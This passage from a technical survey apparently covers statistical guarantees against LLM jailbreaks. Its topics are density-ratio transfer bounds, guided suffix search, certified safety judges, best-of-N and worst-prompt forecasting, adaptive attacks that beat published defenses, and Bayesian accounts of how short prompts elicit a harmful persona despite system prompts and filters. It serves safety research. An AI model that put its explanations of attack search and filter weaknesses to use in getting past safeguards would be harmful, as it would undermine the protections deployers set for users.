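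The case of an attacker who sees only whether each prompt succeeded resembles the two-response example. If the attacker picks at random among the successes, or among all the draws when there are none, selecting from a million draws shifts the prompt distribution by only 8.1 nats. With 8.1 nats, the two-outcome inequality gives the correct success rate of 63%, while the looser figure of 12.8 nats gives an upper limit of 94%.

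*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from the KL divergence up to the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Its formula approaches ln N at the upper end, which matches the cap of N on the ratio.

Because models sample their responses at random, attackers can learn how likely a prompt is to succeed, as well as whether it succeeded once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response shows a given behavior. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among n random prompts. To do this, they convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln(probability)), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The plot is often close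 to a straight line at the highest scores, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to make the forecast.

A language model wrote the test prompts, which requested dangerous chemical and biological information. Results from at most 1,000 evaluation prompts were used to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and the misuse tests cover only attackers who don't adapt.

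The line can also fail within that setting. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the worst prompts in deployment may be of a rare kind that the evaluation missed, so the highest evaluation scores may carry little information about them. On real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. To fix this, they fine-tune the model so that its worst scores continue the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Even a perfect forecast would describe only the worst of n random draws, and an adversary who searches for bad prompts may find much worse ones.

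### Searching with feedback

There are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. If just one of them makes a model comply with a certain request, an attacker who tried suffixes at random would need around 10⁹⁰ attempts, which is more than any computer could make.

If the model's responses reveal when any one token is correct, the attacker can find the first token in at most 32,000 attempts, then the second, and so on, finishing all 20 within 640,000 attempts. Real models' responses are noisier, which makes the search harder, but many suffixes may work, and the attacker needs only one.

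Information theory gives a minimum number of queries for such searches. Singling out one suffix among 10⁹⁰ takes about 299 bits, so an attacker who learns one bit from each response needs roughly 300 queries, and one who learns a tenth of a bit needs about 3,000. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) compared attacks on seven language models this way in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimating how much information each response gave about whether an attack would succeed and counting the queries that attackers needed.

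Attackers who saw only the text of the response needed about a thousand queries. Access to the model's numerical scores for possible tokens reduced this to about a hundred, and access to its written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For adaptive attacks, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information per query. Attacks that ignored the responses needed far more queries and did not follow that pattern. These figures cover three kinds of attack, and for jailbreaks, success meant only that an automated moderation tool flagged the response as harmful. A stricter test might require more queries, though there is no reason to think it would require nearly as many as random search.

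The number of queries therefore does not limit the density ratio in a guided search, where each response changes which prompts the attacker tries next. After a few rounds, the candidates may be ones that P would almost never produce. In the random attack, every candidate is a fresh draw from P, so N attempts can make a prompt at most N times likelier to be the final choice. If P spreads its probability evenly over the 20-token suffixes, the attacker with the faulty lock ends with a density ratio of 10⁹⁰ and a KL divergence of 207 nats. The same number of random draws, 640,000, would have given a ratio of at most 640,000 and a divergence of at most 12.4 nats.

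An attacker can search on another model and then send the finished prompt to the deployed model just once. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested prompts developed against one Llama 3 model on five other models. The prompts that transferred best came from a separate model of natural text that generates a prompt to fit a given harmful response. An attacker can also copy a published prompt without searching.

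### Where a cap could come from

To use any of these inequalities, a deployer has to know a limit on C, on the KL divergence or on the total variation before the prompts arrive. Distributionally robust methods use such limits to control the worst average loss over every Q within a stated distance of P.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds that hold for all reweightings of the data, or of groups within it, whose density ratio is at most 1/α. The paper also allows a second limit, on a divergence such as KL. With the ratio limit alone, the worst-case expected loss is the average loss over the worst α share of cases, known as the conditional value at risk. For example, α = 1% allows a ratio of up to 100 and gives the average loss over the worst 1% of cases.

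A larger permitted ratio also requires more data. When every example is its own group and the model is fixed in advance, the gap their inequality allows between the measured worst-case loss and its expected value is 1/α times the ordinary gap. With a loss between 0 and 1, a million examples and δ = 5%, the gap is 0.14 percentage points for a ratio of 1, about 14 points for a ratio of 100, and more than 100 points for a ratio of 1,000. Simple failure rates can be bounded with less data. If a fixed model shows no failures on a million random prompts, then p is below three in a million with 95% confidence, and multiplying by a ratio of 1,000 bounds the failure rate on selected prompts at only 0.3%.

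Atbir and colleagues tested their bounds with small neural networks on four datasets in which some classes were rare. They found that they could not use the bound to choose α, because it is always tightest at α = 1, where it allows no reweighting. The user has to decide how much selection to allow for, and allowing for more weakens the bound.

Bounds for language models have the same gap. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify a model against uniformly random disturbances of its input within a box of volume V, and then transfer the result to other disturbances:

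failure probability ≤ C · V · (failure probability under uniform disturbances) + ε

Here C · V limits the density ratio inside the box, and ε limits the probability of landing outside it. The paper says this assumption rules out "pathological concentrations in small volumes". An attacker who always applies the most damaging disturbance produces such a concentration. As the paper's title makes clear, the method is for disturbances that were not chosen to do harm.

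*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a model on preference data against the worst distribution within a KL divergence of ρ, a number the developer supplies. Hu and colleagues do address adversarial prompts directly. They train on prompts generated by their model of natural text. They assume that the loss never exceeds M in size and that the generated prompts are within an average total variation of ε from the real ones, and prove that the average loss on the two differs by at most 2Mε. Even if ε were zero, the bound would apply only to the average loss over natural text, and they say most attacks optimized against one model use prompts that are unlikely in natural text.

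Another approach uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move from one input to another. A bound based on this distance can cover prompts that P never produces, if they are close to ones it does. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives a worst-case bound that depends on a transport budget instead of the sample size. But the theorem again takes the budget as given, and a jailbreak can be far from every prompt in the sample.

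The ratio can also be learned from data. Enabe and Provasi train a network to estimate it from samples of both distributions, then weight each example from P by the estimate. Errors in the estimated ratio create a bias that more data from P cannot remove. Large weights also let a few examples dominate the average. If Q lies entirely in a region with a thousandth of P's probability, only about 1,000 of a million examples from P get nonzero weight. The bigger obstacle for jailbreaks is that the method needs a sample from Q, which the attacker may not choose until after the model's release.

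Open access to a model does not cap how far a user's prompt distribution can depart from the certified distribution P. A text box accepts any string that fits, and a person who types x has chosen a distribution that gives x probability 1. If x has probability 10⁻³⁰ under P, that single message produces a density ratio of 10³⁰ and a KL divergence of 69 nats. Limiting messages per user slows an adversary's search but caps neither figure. A deployer could enforce a cap by replacing free text with a menu of prompts, though few people would want a chatbot that worked this way. With a menu of 100 prompts, all equally likely under P and together making up all of it, the density ratio could never exceed 100.

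A deployer who has a sample of attackers' prompts can instead certify the model on those prompts. Lamb and colleagues did this for one of their safety judges, whose certified distribution consists of jailbreak attempts. When the distribution changes, their method computes a new certificate for the same judge in one pass over a labeled sample from the new distribution. The density ratio is then 1 again, as long as attackers keep drawing their prompts from that distribution.

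## Adding known attacks to the sample

The most direct way to cover jailbreaks is to include them in the certified distribution, as Lamb and colleagues did when certifying safety judges. These judges take a prompt, a response or both as input, and a deployer can add one to a chatbot to block whatever it labels unsafe.

### Certificates for safety judges

They started from five public judges: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and three of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on four benchmarks and computed certificates at δ = 5%. Because they trained and certified on the same labeled examples, they used a compression bound. The description length L includes only the description of the fine-tuning update, called an adaptor, as in Zhu and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning.

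The usual kind of adaptor, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with 300,567 labeled training examples, these adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Even at 0.8 million bits, the compression formula puts the certified error 96 percentage points above the measured error, so the bound is vacuous.

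Lamb and colleagues therefore designed a much smaller adaptor, LoRA-GT. It has between one and four trainable numbers per layer, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to all of the layer's weights. After training, they round these numbers to a few bits each and store one scale factor for the whole network. In the smallest version for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the numbers and the scale take 80 bits, compared with 576 if every layer stored its own scale. With a sample of only 792, an 80-bit description gives a gap of about 19 points.

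| Benchmark | Labeled examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Measured error, LoRA-GT | Measured error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (jailbreak attempts) | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

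The ranges cover the five judges. Standard LoRA had lower measured error, but its certificate was vacuous in every case, so the judges with useful certificates are not the most accurate. The certificates are weakest on Egida, which has the smallest sample and is the only one of the four benchmarks made up of jailbreak attempts.

An ordinary held-out test often gives a tighter guarantee here too. Lamb and colleagues held out 196 Egida examples, and their compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard got 14.3% of them wrong. From that result, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee of at most 23% error, compared with 38.2% from the compression certificate. In their own comparison on Egida, held-out guarantees became tighter than compression guarantees once they set aside about 10% of the training data.

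They also certify the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). The score matters to a deployer who blocks responses when the judge's probability that they are unsafe exceeds a threshold. The certified scores were 0.129–0.160 on BeaverTails but 0.307–0.337 on Egida. A judge that always answered "50%" would score 0.25, so the Egida figures guarantee little about the quality of the probabilities.

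The certified error gives equal weight to blocking a harmless response and approving a harmful one. If 30% of the responses in a benchmark were unsafe, a judge that approved everything would have an error of 30%, so a certificate that the error is at most 36% would not rule out such a judge. A deployer worried about jailbreaks would need a separate certificate for the error rate on unsafe responses alone, which would be based on fewer examples.

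### What the jailbreak certificate covers

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes the Egida dataset, which starts from 2,949 dangerous requests in nine public datasets. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues combined these requests with 18 existing styles of attack and two that they produced with a language model. Including the plain requests, this came to 61,830 prompts. They picked 1,000 at random, collected responses from ten language models, and had three people label each response. Lamb and colleagues took their Egida examples from this labeled set.

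The certificate therefore applies only to new prompts drawn from the same collection (very long ones excluded), answered by the same mixture of ten models and labeled in the same way. The labels are also uncertain, since the three people labeling a response agreed with one another only about 75% of the time. The certificate limits disagreement with their majority vote, which may be wrong about some responses.

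Lamb and colleagues explain that the i.i.d. assumption requires the sample and later cases to come from the same distribution, but does not restrict what that distribution contains. It may include jailbreaks and long conversations. Changing the prompt distribution, system prompt or method of sampling responses requires a new certificate, as does switching from the mixture of ten models to just one of them. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, a judge with a 10% error rate on the mixture could be wrong about every response from one model.

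An attacker can also exploit the fact that the error rate is an average, using only prompts from the collection. Each request appears in about 21 forms, the plain one and 20 styles of attack. The best Egida certificate, 36%, would still hold if the judge were wrong about every response to seven of those forms and right about all the others. The judge's measured error was 15.8%, which is still high enough for it to be wrong about every response to three forms. An attacker who found one such form could use it for every request.

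### Repeated draws from known attacks

Attackers can repeat a known attack as often as they like. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, model what happens when an attacker samples k responses to the same request. For this calculation, let P be the probability that one response is safe. It varies from request to request. If the model samples its responses independently, all k are safe with probability P^k. Writing E for the average over requests,

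chance of at least one unsafe response = 1 − E[P^k]

A certificate for single responses still gives some protection when the adversary can try a prompt k times. Let P be the probability that a single response to a given prompt is safe. The average of P^k is never less than (the average of P)^k. So if a single response is unsafe with average probability ε, the chance of at least one unsafe response in k tries is at most 1 − (1−ε)^k.

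How the true figure grows depends on the requests that the model handles most safely, because these are the last to produce an unsafe response. Suppose that some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and that the share of requests with an unsafe probability below x is about c · x^ν when x is small. After k samples, most of the requests that have produced only safe responses are those with an unsafe probability below roughly 1/k. Their share is about c/k^ν. Halder and colleagues prove the exact limiting form,

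E[P^k] ≈ c · Γ(ν+1) · k^(−ν)

where Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant. This is the polynomial regime. If ν is 0.4, the attacker needs nearly six times as many samples to halve the share of requests that have not yet produced an unsafe response. If ν is zero, a share c of requests is effectively never unsafe, and the success rate levels off at 1 − c.

In the exponential regime, even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe response. If p is the highest value that P can approach, and p is below 1, the formula has an extra factor of p^k. With a minimum chance of 1%, this factor is 37% after 100 samples and about 0.004% after 1,000. Nearly every request therefore produces an unsafe response within a number of samples that an automated attacker can easily draw.

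Halder and colleagues observed polynomial growth when they sent plain requests to Llama and OLMo chat models. Adding an adversarial suffix produced much faster growth on a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the polynomial curve. Biroli (2026) disputes this account in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that testing a finite set of requests can produce the exponential regime and that the power law's exponent drifts as attempts increase.

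*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a special case of the polynomial regime to forecast the success rate of repeated attempts. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. In one simulated case, the average chance is 9.1%, and the formula gives a success rate of about 74% after 100 attempts, 89% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. If every request had the same 9.1% chance, all 100 attempts would fail for only about one request in 14,000. The average chance per attempt is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how much protection remains against a persistent attacker.

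They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found an attack that was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks or defenses by a single attempt can give the wrong order. They warn that the fitted curve describes one set of requests and one way of attacking, and may change if either does.

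### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when an attacker draws many different prompts from a distribution. As the previous section described, they estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability (the chance that one response shows the unwanted behavior) and extend a straight line through the ten highest scores.

The line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values among many random draws follow one of three families of distributions, even if the distribution of the draws themselves is unknown. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. With their scoring rule, this means that minus the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one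 time in 10,000. Minus the base-10 logarithm has then fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts would succeed 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 would succeed 1.7% of the time.

Across all the misuse tests, forecasts of the worst prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test prompts. Larger test sets made the forecasts more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

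They also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds when the model answers each of them once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, this is

1 − (1−p₁) · (1−p₂) · … · (1−pₙ)

The chance can be high even if each prompt nearly always fails. These forecasts, made from 1,000 test prompts, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the many other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

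The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that past usage is representative of future prompts. They hope this will often be true, but acknowledge that adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model. They suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release, so that developers can update the forecast as usage changes. This helps when usage changes gradually, but it gives less warning of an attack that works the first time anyone tries it on the deployed model.

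### When the attacks change

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a collection of attacks goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, partly by sampling from archived copies of a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The study assumes attackers did not know about the detector, so this increase came from changing habits alone.

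Weekly retraining largely solved the problem in Piet and colleagues' data, reducing misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector labeled the new prompts itself and then trained on those labels. This works as long as new attacks are similar enough to old ones for the current detector to label them correctly, and they report that it fails on completely new kinds of attack. It also can't provide a new certificate, because a bound computed from the detector's own labels would only limit how often the new detector's output differs from the old one's, and both might miss the same jailbreak.

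New prompts can cause a much larger drop. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public judges, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that Lamb and colleagues later fine-tuned. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of novelty, since 600 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. All ten judges did worse on the new prompts, but one dropped by only 6.5 points.

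Young suspects that some public test prompts had leaked into the judges' training data. Such a leak would also matter for the certificates, because the bound requires the starting model to be fixed independently of the sample. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in that training data. If the benchmarks were in it, the adaptor's 80 bits would no longer account for everything the judge had learned from the sample, and the certificate could be too low.

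Attackers who study a defense can do far more damage than ordinary drift. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12.

The low rates and the high ones can both be correct, because they are averages over different prompts. Suppose a judge misses 1% of the attacks in a large collection, and an attacker then develops a new attack that the judge misses 90% of the time. The 1% figure is still correct for the collection. The transfer inequalities give no useful bound on the miss rate for the new attack, because its prompts had probability zero in the collection and the density ratio is therefore infinite.

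Adding the new attack to the collection can still leave the judge's average miss rate far below the attacker's success rate. If the attack makes up 5% of the enlarged collection, the average miss rate rises to about 5.5%, but the attacker still succeeds 90% of the time. Retraining on the enlarged collection may stop that attack, but the new judge will make different mistakes, and attackers will look for them. Each round can end with a valid certificate for the attacks collected so far, but however many rounds are run, the certificates don't cover attacks chosen after the latest judge is deployed.

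Developers can avoid part of the difficulty by sampling attackers instead of prompts. They would freeze the whole system, recruit attackers at random from some population, and give each one the same time and access to try to break it. Each attacker's entire effort then counts as one example, however much that person adapts. If 300 attackers worked independently and all failed, developers could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such attackers would succeed.

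This guarantee would cover further attackers from the same population, with the same resources, working alone against the same frozen system. But real attackers share what they find, as they did on the jailbreak website in 2023. If 1% of attackers can break the system and one of them publishes a working prompt, the other 99% can copy it.

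## How a prompt can steer an accurate predictor into harmful text

Certificates for collected attacks don't cover later attacks. A bound on log loss that holds for every prompt would cover them, but it could still allow harmful text. A model with low log loss accurately predicts what the source would write next, and after some prompts the source would write something harmful. For example, given the first half of a fraudulent letter, an accurate model would generate the rest of the letter.

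### When the accurate response is the harmful one

The earlier inequality, in which the model's probability of a forbidden response is at most its excess log loss, assumed that the source never gives such a response. Suppose instead that at some prompt the source gives one with probability b and the model gives one with probability q. The two-outcome inequality for KL divergence then applies to responses:

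excess log loss ≥ b · ln(b/q) + (1−b) · ln((1−b)/(1−q))

If b is 90% and a theorem guarantees an excess of at most 0.01 nats at every prompt, then q must be at least 85%, so the theorem guarantees a harmful response most of the time.

By the same formula, a safer model that keeps q to 1% at this prompt has an excess of at least 3.8 nats. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove a more general result in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. Whenever safety rules exclude the ideal prediction on more than a negligible share of cases, some excess remains regardless of the amount of data or training. Their example is a harmless one, in which a system estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care but may not go above a fixed cap. If the correct estimate is 90% and the cap is 50%, the excess is at least 0.37 nats.

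The conflict has little effect on the average excess. If one in a million prompts is like the fraudulent letter, the safe model's average excess rises by about four millionths of a nat. A bound on the average therefore allows both the safe model and the harmful one, while a tight bound at every prompt rules out the safe one. The conflict disappears if the source responds safely to hostile prompts, as a trusted demonstrator might. A later section covers learning from such a demonstrator.

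### The prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyze how a prompt brings a model to this point. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some trait, such as politeness. A model's behavior after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

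model's probability of a text = α · P₋(text) + (1−α) · P₊(text)

The weight α is the bad part's share before the model receives any prompt. The idea is that training text comes from many kinds of writers, and an analyst can sort them into two groups.

A prompt changes the weights because it is evidence about which part is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

odds of the bad part = α/(1−α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

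A second quantity, β, describes how quickly this evidence can build up. When P₋ writes a text, each new sentence is likelier under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of that ratio must average more than β at every length. Over n sentences the total averages more than βn. At least one text must reach the average, so some prompt of n sentences raises the odds to at least

α/(1−α) · e^(βn)

For small α this is about α · e^(βn). If α is e⁻¹⁸, or one in 66 million, a random sample of a million texts would probably contain nothing from the bad part. With β = 5, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by 148. The bad part's weight rises to about 5% after three sentences, 88% after four and 99.9% after five.

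Theorem 1 turns this into a sufficient prompt length. It assumes that α is above zero and that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every prompt. Then for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

The first term is the evidence needed to overcome the bad part's low starting weight, and the second is the further evidence needed to reduce the good part's remaining influence to ε. The ln 4 comes from rounding in the proof. The good part can shift the average score by at most 2 · (1−α)/α · P₊(s)/P₋(s), and the proof uses a prompt for which P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4.

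From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of 1.1 to 6.7 sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad part a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences even at β = 5.

### System prompts, refusals and filters

A deployer can put evidence on the other side. A system prompt is text that the deployer places before whatever the user types, and a protective one raises the odds of the good part. For a system prompt of m sentences that is typical of P₊, Theorem 2 lengthens the sufficient prompt by

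(β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(m/δ) + 1

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that each protective sentence provides, σ² limits how much the evidence varies per sentence, and δ is the chance that the result fails. In one experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. With those values and δ = 10%, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. This makes the attack harder, but the added length grows only in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

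In a conversation, each of the model's well-behaved replies, including refusals, becomes part of the context and also counts as evidence for P₊. The attacker therefore needs extra text in proportion to what the model has written. An attacker who sends everything in one message doesn't need this extra text.

Best-of-n filtering with a reward function that favors good behavior adds even less protection. A bad response gets through only if all n responses came from the bad part, so the attacker has to reduce the good part's weight to roughly ε/n. This takes ln(n)/β more sentences.

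| Starting weight of the bad part | β | Sufficient length, no filter | Sufficient length, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million | 20 | 1.1 sentences | 1.4 sentences |
| 1 in 11 trillion | 20 | 1.7 sentences | 2.0 sentences |
| 1 in 66 million | 5 | 4.3 sentences | 5.7 sentences |
| 1 in 11 trillion | 5 | 6.7 sentences | 8.1 sentences |

Multiplying the computation by a thousand therefore adds at most 1.4 sentences. A cleverer way of favoring good responses may not help much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between average reward and KL divergence from the original model, and finds that best-of-n comes close to it in tests on safety and summarization. The filter theorem assumes that one of the n responses must be sent, so it does not cover a filter that may reject all of them.

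### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a network, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on statements expressing an undesirable trait to represent P₋, and used the original chat model as P₊. The estimates of β, β′ and σ² above come from this pair, with disagreeableness as the trait.

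In a second test, the chat model represented the whole mixture. The bad stand-in wrote prompts of increasing length, and the researchers measured the KL divergence from the stand-in to the chat model after each sentence. In theory, this divergence starts near ln(1/α), falls by about β per sentence and levels off at zero. A line fitted to the first three sentences reached zero at about 3 sentences, which is the estimate of ln(1/α)/β. The researchers themselves classified 32 of the chat model's responses after each sentence and found that the responses turned disagreeable at about that length. Adding the default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

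The agreement is encouraging, but the two tests don't fit together well because the same chat model serves as the good part in one and as the mixture in the other. The researchers could do this because they trained two versions of the bad stand-in on differently formatted text. The chat model kept behaving well after prompts from one version but behaved badly after prompts from the other.

The version that the chat model resisted cannot be a component of that model with any weight in the suggested range. If P₋ has weight α in a mixture, it can give a text at most 1/α times the probability that the whole model gives it. In the experiment, this ratio grew by a factor of about e²⁰ per sentence, so it passed e³⁰ within two sentences. The experiment therefore shows that some text from a badly behaved writer can lead the model to behave badly, but not that every such writer is a component of the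 model.

They repeated the second test on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training, and estimated a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, which would partly cancel the benefit. For example, if ln(1/α) rose from 6 to 30 while β rose from 2 to 10, the bad part would become 26 billion times rarer, but the crossing point would stay at three sentences. The evidence for this conjecture is thin, since the prompts for the pretrained model used a different format and the difference in β may not come from safety training alone.

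### A bound that guarantees imitation of harm

Su, Kempe and Ullrich, in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from an ordinary generalization bound. They call a prompt harmful if the source nearly always answers it with harmful text. The imitation error at a prompt is the total variation distance between the source's responses and the model's. Let α now stand for the share of harmful prompts in the training distribution. With high probability over the training sample,

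average imitation error on harmful prompts ≤ (1/α) · (training error + complexity term)

The factor 1/α is the density-ratio cap when we look only at a share α of the prompts. But a lower bound on the imitation error can now guarantee a higher rate of harmful text. If the source answers harmful prompts with harmful text at least 95% of the time, and the average imitation error on those prompts is 10%, then the pretrained model answers them with harmful text at least 85% of the time.

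The published estimates are too weak to give such a guarantee. For a model with K parameters and n distinct training prompts, the complexity term is about √(K/2n), and the researchers put n above 10 billion. With n at 10 billion and a billion parameters, the term is 0.22, which is small enough to be informative for prompts in general. For α, the researchers cite Llama 2's developers, whose classifier labeled about 0.2% of training documents as harmful. That makes the factor 500 and the bound at least 112, which is uninformative because imitation error can never exceed 1. Even a million-parameter model gets a bound of at least 3.5. The researchers argue that the true α is well above 0.2%, because the classifier scored documents line by line and would miss harmful text made up of innocent-looking lines. At α = 2%, the million-parameter figure falls to 0.35.

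Their other theorem concerns models after safety training. Fix a harmful request, and suppose that there are n possible responses, of which h are harmful. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if it gives the harmful responses a total probability of at least p. By rewording the request, the attacker can shift the model's response probabilities by a distance of at most ε. Then the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

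1 − D · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n−1))), where a ≈ (h − 1 − (n−1)p) / √((n−1)p(1−p))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is over the models that training could produce, so it is not a success rate per attempt.

The proof considers every way of dividing probability among the n responses. In a uniformly random division, the harmful responses together get about h/n of the probability, so when h/n is well above p, almost every division counts as jailbroken. D measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in the small region of divisions that are not jailbroken, as a multiple of the density under a uniform choice.

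With 101 possible responses, 20 of them harmful, p = 10% and ε = 0.1, a is 3 and the argument of Φ is 4. The safe region then makes up about 0.003% of all divisions. If training did no better than a uniform choice (D = 1), the probability that a jailbreak exists would be at least 99.997%. If D were 10,000, this lower bound would be 68%, and if D were above about 32,000, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Safety training is an attempt to make D as large as possible, and nobody has measured D for a real model. The theorem shows how small a region training must reach, but it doesn't establish that any particular model has a jailbreak.

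The theorem also assumes that safety training leaves harmful responses possible. The usual training objective supports this. It rewards good responses but penalizes KL divergence from the model that existed before safety training. With a penalty weight of λ, the best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability · e^(reward/λ)

A response that had a positive probability before training still has one afterward. For example, if harmful responses had a probability of 10% and their reward is 10λ lower than that of other responses, training lowers their probability to about one in 200,000.

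*Mission Impossible* proposes changing the penalty so that, for harmful requests, it compares the new model with the old model given a safety instruction before the request. This keeps the new model close to a safer set of responses. On one benchmark, the change modestly lowered the average success rate of a range of attacks, from 42% to 37%. A safer basis for comparison can also support guarantees, as the next section explains.

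### Whether real models weigh evidence this way

If a model's probabilities can be written as a mixture, the formula for the odds follows by algebra. Experiments can test whether models contain a persistent bad part, and whether evidence for it accumulates as quickly as β implies.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona that safety training suppresses, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same style. As they added examples, the probability stayed low, then rose sharply and leveled off, following the S-shaped curve that Bayes' rule predicts. Their fitted Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results, and it also predicted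 how many examples would make the language model favor the persona's style. Two other language models of similar size gave similar results.

Evidence built up more slowly than Wolf and colleagues assume in their main theorem. The log odds grew as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below 1, so each new example added less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that a sufficient prompt still exists as long as the total evidence grows without limit, but it may be much longer. If evidence grew with the square root of the prompt's length, the required length in the table would rise from 6.7 sentences to about 45.

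Bigelow and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations. Within a moderate range, this shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as if it had changed α. An operator could use steering to make a bad persona less likely from the start, but a constant shift only raises the number of examples needed to bring that persona out. Very large shifts stopped having a predictable effect. The test used yes-or-no questionnaires and models of up to 9 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about long harmful responses from today's much larger models.

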